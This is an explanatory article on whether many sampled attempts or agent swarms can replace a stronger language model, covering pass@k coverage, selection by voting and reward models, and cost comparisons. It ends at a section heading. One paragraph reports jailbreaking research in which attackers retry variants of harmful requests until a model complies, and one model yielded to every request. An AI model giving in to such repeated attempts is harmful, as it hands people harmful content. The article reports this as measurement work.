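# Can many attempts or many agents substitute for a better mind? The evidence from repeated sampling and multi-agent scaling in language models

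## What are numbers and quality, and how could one turn into the other?

A language model is a computer program that answers questions by writing text, and a user can run it a thousand times on the same question. Suppose one model gets a hard mathematics problem right once in a hundred tries, while a better model gets it right the first time. If the weaker model makes a thousand separate tries, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. The thousand answers almost certainly include a correct one, along with about 990 wrong ones.

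Whether the weaker model has caught up depends on how an answer is chosen from its many attempts. An answer picked at random will be right one time in a hundred, as before. If a program can check each answer, the chosen one will be right nearly every time, and nobody could tell from the result alone which model produced it, though the cost would still differ.

Researchers use two settings to study how far numbers can replace a better mind. In repeated sampling, a model attempts one problem many times. In multi-agent systems, many copies of a model work together on one task.

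### Speed, collectives and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this distinction in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when it gains members or is better organised. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of the encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* defines it less circularly, as a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't in practice, much as humans do things that other animals can't.

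The words "in practice" matter because in principle almost any mind can do anything a computer can. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a message to a mailing list, describes training twenty poodles to perform the elementary operations of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by pushing with a paw when a coloured light comes on. Their brains are then copied into an enormously fast computer, where they execute, step by step, a program that simulates a human genius. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at the same moment, so the output at each step is whatever most of the dogs gave. If each dog erred on one step in ten, independently of the others, half or more of the twenty would err together on only about seven steps in a million.

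The individual poodles have not become cleverer. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the intelligence in this system sits at a higher level than the dogs, just as a brain's intelligence sits at a higher level than its neurons. He distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time, and held that speeding up a mind increases only the quantitative kind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had already made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running fast, and a "strong" form that involves more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

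Both sides can be right. The poodles reach genius because somebody supplied the genius's program, and their numbers only keep it running without errors. For language models, a good way of dividing up the task or a reliable way of recognising a good answer could serve as the program.

Bostrom argues that collectives do best on work that splits into parts, which members can pursue in parallel and, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* relays the argument, verify independently. Examples include building a space shuttle and running a chain of hamburger restaurants. Adding people helps less with looking up a single fact. According to the reading-group guide, a person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one, depending on how much their individual luck varies.

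The guide goes further and suggests that a speed intelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because a single fast mind can work through the parts in turn and loses nothing to communication. It considers diversity a possible exception, since a group brings together different knowledge and approaches, though one fast system could also try varied approaches at different times. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 experiment in which groups' results on puzzles, negotiation and checkers depended more on how well members coordinated than on the intelligence of the average or the cleverest member.

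Science is the obvious human test case, but people disagree about how to interpret it. In the comments below the guide, Phil Goetz argued from his own unpublished count of significant advances that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. He thought this happened because the recognition of good work doesn't scale with scientific activity. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Goetz's count can't separate the two explanations, but his explanation describes the same difficulty as the thousand-answer problem, which here means recognizing good work among journal papers instead of sampled answers.

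Bostrom adds that the three forms differ only in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each is good at now. Their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually build the others, so a large enough collective might design a better mind.

### Samples, verifiers, agents and budgets

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

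$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user sets. If "even" is 9 times as likely as "odd" at $T=1$, it is 81 times as likely at $T=0.5$ and 3 times as likely at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the program takes the top-scoring token every time, so a second run repeats the first. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) therefore sampled at a positive temperature in *Large Language Monkeys*, the study that much of the later work builds on.

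A sample, or attempt, is one complete answer produced in this way. Samples differ because the random draws differ, and a single different token near the start can turn a proof by induction into a proof by contradiction. But because the samples all come from the same model, if it misinterprets a term in the question, most of them will probably contain the same error.

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer. For mathematics written in the programming language Lean, the verifier is Lean's own software, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. For software, it is usually a test suite, which runs the new code and compares the results with the expected ones. A person or a second model trained to score answers can also be a verifier. Brown and colleagues chose five sets of problems, three of which (formal proofs, competitive programming and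 repairs to real software) came with an automatic verifier. The other two were mathematics word problems, which the researchers could mark using an answer key that a user with a new problem would not have.

An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. One attempt by an agent is its whole run from start to finish. An agent team is several agents working on one task, and people often call large teams swarms. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers at the AI company Anthropic. The team had the task of writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Each agent had its own sealed-off virtual machine with a command line, a file editor and Lean. The lead was instructed to split the problem into parts and hand them out, and the agents used a shared database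 to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

Such a team can split a problem among its agents, if the problem can be divided, whereas in repeated sampling each sample is an independent try at the whole problem. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a graph of steps in which each step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. In a standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on a waiting step whenever an agent runs out of steps that are ready. The task therefore takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. A hundred agents can finish a hundred equal, independent steps in the time of one, but if each step needs the one before, only one agent can work at a time.

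All of this takes computation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes the computation used to train a model from the computation used to run it, known as inference. A task's computing budget covers inference, and researchers usually measure it in tokens or in calls to a model. However, tokens from different models take different amounts of computation. Brown and colleagues approximate the work per token as twice the number of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), plus a term that grows with the length of the text. A model with 8 billion parameters can therefore write almost nine answers with the computation that a model with 70 billion needs for one answer of the same length.

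Token budget and waiting time are separate quantities. A thousand ten-minute attempts take about a week if run one after another and ten minutes if run in parallel, but they use the same number of tokens either way. According to *Agents running in parallel get there faster*, a newsletter piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, parallel agents are attractive because they can use many more tokens without making the user wait much longer.

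### When have numbers become quality?

Sandberg's distinction suggests where the conversion has to take place. A thousand runs spread over a thousand problems are quantity in his sense. The same thousand runs on one problem yield quality only if the system ends up with a better solution than a single run would have given. For that claim to hold up, a method has to pass three tests:

1. Does a correct answer appear at all?
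2. Does the system return it?
3. Does the method beat spending the same budget on one stronger or longer-running model?

Researchers measure whether correct answers appear by coverage, also written pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Coverage is only meaningful for a number of samples that someone could feasibly generate. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text a probability above zero would reach full coverage with unlimited samples, and their title alludes to the monkeys who type at random until they produce Shakespeare. A monkey with thirty keys would need about $10^{74}$ tries to type one particular answer of fifty characters.

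An average single-attempt score can also mislead, because two models with the same score can benefit very differently from repeated tries. A model that is right on 1% of its tries may have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case a thousand tries at each will solve nearly all of them. Or it may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others, in which case the extra 999 tries add nothing.

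To return a correct answer, a system must choose one answer from many without being told which is correct. This is selection, which Brown and colleagues call precision. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answers. If a correct answer appears among the attempts for 90% of problems but the system returns a correct one for only 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points. With a perfect verifier, the gap is zero.

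Showing that a thousand runs of a model beat one run of the same model doesn't show that the money was well spent. That requires a comparison with what the same budget could buy from a stronger model. Brown and colleagues compared costs on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model of the time, solved 29.62% of the issues for a total of $10.80. Single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39, and single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. The weaker model therefore solved more issues for less money. But an issue counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, so the model didn't have to pick out the correct attempt. A programmer with a new bug may have no such tests, and would then have to judge five candidate repairs.

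A single model that runs longer is harder for many separate samples to match, for the reason given in the reading-group guide's discussion of speed and collectives. It can look back at its failed attempts and avoid repeating them, while separate samples can all make the same mistake. But the single run takes longer, and it may settle early on a bad idea that a fresh start would have avoided.

### Three readings of the evidence

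Some observers hold that numbers can stand in for quality. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* describes systems that do so much mediocre thinking behind the scenes that a user might perceive a single, super-smart AI. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor began its swarm experiments with the hypothesis that cooperating agents would make tasks of a new scale and complexity possible. Mollick (2026) had expected that people would have to design organisations of agents themselves, but concluded in *The Dot and the Swarm* that AI can also learn to organise work.

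Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, thinks that adding agents mainly increases speed. He argues that more agents get through many problems sooner, but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He grants that the data are more limited than he would like and that the returns may change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* includes a related limit in a model of research, where progress depends partly on how quickly technology raises the maximum amount of useful parallel work.

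Others think that whether numbers can substitute for quality depends on the verifier. Brown and colleagues found that extra coverage directly improved results where a program could check the answers, but that common selection methods levelled off where none could. *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* forecasts that the gains from reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree from more inference, will stay confined to abilities whose results someone can verify. If that is right, a thousand agents could match a great mathematician on a Lean proof but do little better than one agent on a business plan.

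## How far does the share of solved problems rise with more attempts?

Coverage usually keeps rising for hundreds or thousands of attempts, but each new attempt adds less than the one before. In the founding study, Brown and colleagues gave two of Meta's Llama 3 models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder word problems (MATH), formal proofs in Lean (MiniF2F) and competitive programming (CodeContests). On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, they stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money, because each attempt is a full agent run.

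DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On all five problem sets, GPT-4o solved the most problems when each model had a single attempt, but the weaker models beat that score when given enough attempts.

Small models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

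Newer, far stronger models also gain from repeated attempts, though on very hard problems the gains can shrink quickly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. One run solved 29% of them, and 32 runs together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5.

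The gains were steadier in *GSM-Infinite* (2025), which used artificial word problems with an adjustable number of arithmetic operations. Each time the researchers multiplied the number of attempts by the same factor, the overall score rose by about the same amount, so steady gains required exponentially more computation. The extra attempts also helped less as the problems got longer.

### How researchers measure coverage

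To measure pass@3, a researcher could draw three samples per problem and check whether any of them is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Brown and colleagues instead drew a larger number of samples, $n$, and counted the correct ones, $c$. They then calculated what share of all possible groups of $k$ samples would contain at least one correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

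The fraction is the share of groups in which every sample is wrong. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and $k = 3$, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain only wrong samples, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. The benchmark's coverage is the average pass@$k$ over all its problems.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. A more obvious method is to calculate 1 − 0.8³ from the observed success rate of 0.2, which gives 0.49, but this method underestimates the true value on average.

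If the true success rate $p$ of a single attempt is known, however, the simple formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives the exact chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. With a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of at least one success. It takes about 300 attempts to reach 95%.

Independence here means that, once the problem and its success rate are fixed, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found almost no dependence between separately sampled attempts at the same problem. Errors that the attempts share, such as misreading the question, are already included in the success rate. The formula doesn't apply to an agent that reads its own failed attempts before trying again.

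### Why the curve for a whole benchmark is so slow

For a single problem, the chance of still having no correct answer shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with every attempt. Benchmark curves flatten out much sooner. Brown and colleagues found that many roughly follow $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $c$ is now coverage and $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data. Under this formula, the unsolved share eventually shrinks as a power of $k$, far slower than exponential decay. The fit is loose in places, most visibly for the formal proofs.

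Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why the rise is slow in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that the chance of any single problem remaining unsolved falls exponentially with more attempts. The share solved across a benchmark rises more slowly because success rates differ widely between problems and the easy ones are solved early. After $k$ attempts, most of the unsolved problems have success rates below roughly $1/k$, and further progress depends on how many such problems there are.

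Bay and Yearick work this out for success rates that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of problems with success rate $p$ is then proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ puts more problems near zero. To get the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts, one multiplies by $(1-p)^k$ and adds up over all $p$. The multiplication only changes the second exponent, from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+k-1$, which gives

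$$\text{unsolved share} = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

for large $k$. $B$ is the beta function, the total area under such a curve, and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, a hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved share only tenfold.

The table gives the coverage of four imaginary benchmarks. On each of them, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

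| Attempts per problem | Every problem at 1% | Beta, α = 1 | Beta, α = ½ | A fifth impossible, the rest at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 43% | 57% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 91% | 78% | 80% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99% | 93% | 80% |

Coverage on the four benchmarks is nearly the same at ten attempts but differs widely at a thousand. Bay and Yearick also prove that, for a given average success rate, coverage is highest when every problem has the same success rate. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ therefore overestimates coverage when success rates vary across problems.

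The beta distribution is one example of a more general result. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of success rates near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, the unsolved share eventually falls like $k^{-b}$. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the benchmark's curve implies a tail of very hard problems with that shape.

A case where the power law fails supports the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many variations of a harmful request until a model complies. For most models, the share of the 159 requests still failing fell as a power law. It fell faster for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had no tail of hard cases and complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts.

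*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a similar curve from a mix of easy and difficult problems, but it also showed that a certain pattern of correlation between attempts could produce such a curve. We can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right, but the exponential curves for individual problems favour the mix of easy and difficult problems.

A crude model from Epoch AI suggests one reason why so many problems have success rates near zero. If a solution takes ten steps and a language model gets each step right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds about once in a thousand, and the language model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. With twenty steps, it needs about 727,000. Modest differences in length therefore produce very large differences in success rate, which would also explain the dwindling gains on longer problems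 in *GSM-Infinite*.

### Where the curve ends

In the table's last column, coverage stops at 80%. Bay and Yearick prove that, in general, coverage with unlimited attempts approaches the share of problems whose success rate is above zero. In practice, a success rate of one in a trillion is effectively zero.

A finite experiment can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. Suppose 1,000 attempts at each of 100 problems leave 20 problems without a single success. If the model can never solve those 20, coverage will never pass 80%. But if each has a success rate of one in 100,000, the chance of seeing no success in all 20,000 attempts at them was still 82%. In that case, a million attempts per problem would almost certainly solve all 20.

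*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) gives the general form of this problem. An experiment with $n$ attempts per problem can determine only the average success rate, the average of its square, and so on up to the $n$th power. Coverage at a larger $k$ also depends on the averages of higher powers, which adding more problems to the benchmark can't determine. Any forecast beyond $n$ attempts therefore rests on an assumption about how success rates are distributed.

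Some assumptions give better forecasts than others. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and the early part of a curve may be steeper than the rest. Suppose the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is $0.95/k + 0.05/k^{0.1}$. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 13% at ten, and a straight line through those two points predicts 0.24% at 1,000. The true figure is 2.6%, about ten times as high, because the second term shrinks slowly and by then makes up most of the unsolved share.

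Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem and spend more of their samples on the hardest problems. Using 10,000 samples for a whole benchmark, they predicted the results of drawing 10,000 samples for every problem more accurately than earlier methods did. But a beta distribution never assigns any share of the problems a success rate of exactly zero, so it implies that coverage will eventually reach 100%, whatever the data look like.

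Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5 would keep solving more FrontierMath problems with more attempts. Each doubling of attempts added about one percentage point less than the one before, which suggested that the share solved would level off below 50%. Epoch AI then picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. None of the 1,000 runs succeeded. The chance of this would be about 0.004% if GPT-5 had a 1% success rate on all ten problems, but 37% if the rate were 0.1%. The test therefore rules out a large pool of unsolved problems that GPT-5 would solve on about 1% of attempts, but not a large pool that it would solve on about 0.1%.

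Switching models helped less than one might expect. Across all of Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, which used models from several companies, 57% of the problems were solved at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, probably because it alone could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that even running all these systems endlessly would solve less than 70% of the problems.

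That estimate now looks shaky because it allowed for errors in only 10% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision of the benchmark addressed errors in 42% of them. When the official answer is wrong, a correct solution always counts as a failure, so the problem looks impossible. Some of the apparent limit may have come from wrong official answers.

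Even a real failure to solve a problem in many attempts may not persist after further training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a programming problem that a model never solved in 1,024 attempts. After further training, the model solved it in 74 of 1,024 attempts.

### Lucky guesses and sound solutions

Researchers often treat coverage as a measure of what a model can do. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, uses coverage in up to 2,048 attempts to compare the range of problems models can solve before and after pruning, the removal of parts of a network. This is reasonable because single-attempt accuracy is a poor measure of rare successes. Training often raises accuracy while lowering coverage, as *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) notes.

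But a short answer can be right by luck. One of the pruning study's problem sets is the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random from that range would match the answer to about 87% of the problems within 2,048 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, and comparing two models is safer than relying on either one's score alone, but coverage this high on such a test is weak evidence of mathematical ability. FrontierMath avoids this problem because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that nobody would guess by chance.

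Brown and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from correct reasoning by reading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems, all with the right final answer. They judged 96 (91%) to be valid. For problems that the model got right in at most 10% of its attempts, 11 of 15 solutions were valid and one was faulty. The other three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model got credit for giving that wrong answer at least three times, while the 70-billion-parameter model never gave it in 10,000 attempts and was marked as failing the problem.

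This is good evidence against pure guessing, but only for easy problems and a model that could solve most of them. The model got 84 of the 128 problems right in at least three quarters of its attempts, and only five problems were in the hardest group. The check doesn't extend to Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. Coverage can't show whether a model that is right once in 400 tries reasoned its way to the answer or wrote down plausible small numbers until one matched.

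Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, got a very different result on harder material. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, and gave it 441 geometry problems, 406 of which a specialised solver had failed to solve. The model had to write a derivation and end with a number. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time on average, and at least one of 16 attempts was right for 68.9% of the problems. The best selection method they report for this set returned the right answer for only 38.0%.

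They then took 195 of the covered problems and, for each, chose one derivation that reached the correct answer. A second model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the derivation followed from the given facts, without being told whether the answer was right. It accepted 12, rejected 181 and marked two as uncertain. Common faults included applying theorems where their conditions didn't hold and inventing geometric relations.

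The judge may have been too strict. About 12% of its rejections depended on facts about the figure that the written description didn't fully settle, and a single bad step was enough for it to reject a derivation that was otherwise mostly right. But human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, and another model agreed with 33 of 34. Yue and Qu don't claim that the 6% rate holds for all of the model's correct answers. Even if the judge was wrong about half of the derivations it rejected, though, about half of the 195 correct answers would still lack a sound argument.

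Together, the two audits suggest that lucky answers are a greater risk when problems are hard for the model and only the final number is checked, but neither shows how common they are in general. This risk largely disappears when the answer is a Lean proof, since a proof found by luck is still valid. The same is true of working code, to the extent that its tests are thorough.

A model may solve a hard problem with a different skill from the one the problem was meant to test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

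### When many cheap attempts beat a better model

If a small model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has an 8.6% chance of solving it at least once in nine attempts. A larger model that costs nine times as much per attempt, roughly the ratio between the two Llama 3 models, is better value only if it solves that problem more than 8.6% of the time.

Brown and colleagues compared the smaller and larger models at equal computation. The smaller model always had the higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and the formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. A pattern they noticed among models of the same family may partly explain this difference. The models' coverage curves have similar shapes but are shifted sideways when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the smaller model needs a roughly constant multiple of the larger one's attempts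 to reach the same coverage. If the larger model's computation per attempt exceeds the smaller's by more than that multiple, the smaller model has the higher coverage at nearly every budget. If it exceeds it by less, the larger model does.

The same reasoning makes the SWE-bench Lite result harder to interpret. Five DeepSeek attempts cost less than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved more issues. But the 56% figure came from 250 DeepSeek attempts, which cost $1.80 per issue at the listed price, enough for ten Claude attempts. The price comparison includes only single attempts by Claude, so it doesn't show which model would have solved more issues at that budget.

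Yue and Qu's geometry results offer a more recent comparison, though with small models. Going from 8 to 16 attempts with the 7-billion-parameter model raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%. At 16 attempts, switching to a 14-billion-parameter model, which needs about twice the computation per token, added only 2.8 points. On these problems, that last doubling of attempts raised coverage about three times as much as doubling the model's size.

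All these comparisons assume that a verifier can find the right attempt and that the small model has some chance of success. Pythia solved no CodeContests problems, so no price cut would have made it competitive.

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, shows how much a better model can add. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of its problems, the same share as a single run of the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. By then, the runs Epoch AI had recorded across all models had together solved 20 of the 48 problems, or 42%. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 98% on the tier. Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed seven, so the two tests aren't identical. But even if all 20 problems solved earlier are among the 43 in the revised tier, the new model solved about 20 that no recorded run had.

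## Without a verifier, can the right answer be picked out?

Without a verifier, the right answer can usually be picked out only when it is also the model's most common one. Brown and colleagues tried three common selection methods on their 128 MATH problems, using samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the success rate of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, the model had produced a correct answer to 126 of the problems, and this method selected a correct answer for 53.

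None of the three methods uses the answer key. The simplest is the majority vote, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common answer even if it has less than half of the votes. Best-of-n returns the answer that gets the highest score from a reward model, which is trained to estimate the quality of answers. The third method takes a vote but weights each sample by its reward score.

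The methods did help at first. Bay and Yearick calculate that a single sample from this collection, with no selection, is right 27% of the time. Choosing among 100 samples raised accuracy by more than 13 percentage points, and going from 100 to 10,000 samples added about one more.

### Why voting stops improving

Suppose a model gives each possible answer $a$ to a problem with probability $p(a)$. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples containing $a$ approaches $p(a)$ as the number of samples grows, so the most probable answer, called the modal answer, almost surely wins the vote. The vote's accuracy on that problem therefore approaches 100% if the modal answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

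Averaging over a whole benchmark gives the limit that Bay and Yearick prove:

$$\text{vote accuracy} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{share of problems whose modal answer is correct}$$

Once there are enough samples to identify the model's most common answer, drawing more can't change the result of a vote. One correct sample in a thousand is enough for coverage but has almost no effect on the vote.

Whether the right answer can be picked out without a verifier depends heavily on how often the wrong answers agree, as two invented problems show. On both, 30% of samples are correct. On the first, 40% of samples share one wrong answer, perhaps because the question is easy to misread in a particular way, and the remaining 30% each contain a different mistake. On the second, every wrong sample contains a different mistake.

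| Samples | Coverage on either problem | Vote accuracy, shared error | Vote accuracy, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% | 86% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 11% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The two problems have the same coverage and single-sample accuracy, but with enough samples the vote is always wrong on the first and always right on the second. On the first problem, ten samples are slightly better than one because the scattered mistakes soon have too few votes to win. After that, only the correct answer and a more common wrong one can still win, and each further sample makes the wrong one more likely to do so.

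The vote takes more samples to settle when the two most common answers are closer in frequency. The more common answer's average lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root. If the two answers make up 40% and 30% of samples on average, about 190 samples give the more common one a 95% chance of being ahead. At 35.5% and 34.5%, it would take about 19,000.

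Best-of-n doesn't have to hit the same limit, because a reward model can in principle pick out an answer that occurs only once. But real reward models make mistakes, and in Brown and colleagues' test best-of-n also levelled off at around 100 samples.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

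A majority's accuracy can rise quickly as voters are added. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right just 74% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and List and Goodin proved a version for that case. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, even if most votes are wrong. In one of their examples, voters choose the correct option 30% of the time and four wrong ones 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. The correct option wins outright 36% of the time with 11 voters, 65% with 51 and 98% with 301. This example is a milder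 form of the invented problem with scattered errors.

Neither version helps with the problem that has the shared error. The samples meet the independence condition, since separate attempts at a fixed problem hardly depend on one another. But they fail the competence condition, because each sample is more likely to contain the popular wrong answer than the right one. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, and a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

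Getting most problems right isn't enough for the theorem to apply to a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of a lying witness. Judges who all hear the same witness tend to make the same mistake, so their votes are correlated even if they never speak to each other. Looking only at trials with that testimony can restore independence, but in those trials each judge is probably wrong, so adding judges makes the verdict worse.

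Repeated samples are in the same position, because they are independent only once the model and the question are fixed. The competence condition must therefore hold for that model on that particular question, regardless of the model's average score. A different model might not make the same mistakes, though different models' errors are often correlated too.

### How large the selection gap is

Bay and Yearick measured the limit on a public collection of 256 samples for each of 500 MATH problems, generated by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. So on 43% of the problems, at least one sample had the right answer but the vote picked a different one.

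The samples were also less varied than their number suggests. Bay and Yearick summarise the variety of answers to a problem by an effective number of answers:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

This equals ten if a model gives ten answers equally often. For the invented problem with the shared error, it is about 1/(0.4² + 0.3²) = 4, because the scattered mistakes add almost nothing to the sum. The median over the 500 problems was about thirteen.

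Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote needs a number of samples of roughly this order. This is only a rule of thumb, because the gap between the two leading answers also matters. For example, the problem with the shared error has only four effective answers, but its vote needs a couple of hundred samples to settle.

In Yue and Qu's geometry study, increasing the number of samples per problem from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of their best selection method, a vote weighted by a trained model's scores, rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%. With 16 samples, a plain majority vote chose the right answer for 33.6% of the problems and best-of-n for 36.5%.

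The weighted vote's success depended heavily on how often the right answer appeared among the 16 samples:

| Correct samples out of 16 | Weighted vote | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 15% |
| Two | 14% | 27% |
| Three or more | 76% | 68% |

Extra sampling raises coverage by finding a first correct answer to a problem that had none, but a vote almost never picks an answer that occurs only once. Best-of-n does better with such rare answers but worse with common ones, because it ignores how often an answer occurs. Problems with few correct samples are also harder to judge, so this comparison doesn't prove that rarity itself causes the failures. But on 75 problems that had few correct samples in one run and several in another, Yue and Qu found that the weighted vote was right 25 percentage points more often in the runs with more correct samples.

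A larger generator didn't close the gap. Switching to the 14-billion-parameter model raised coverage by 2.8 points but raised the weighted vote's accuracy by only 0.6 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

### Where voting works well

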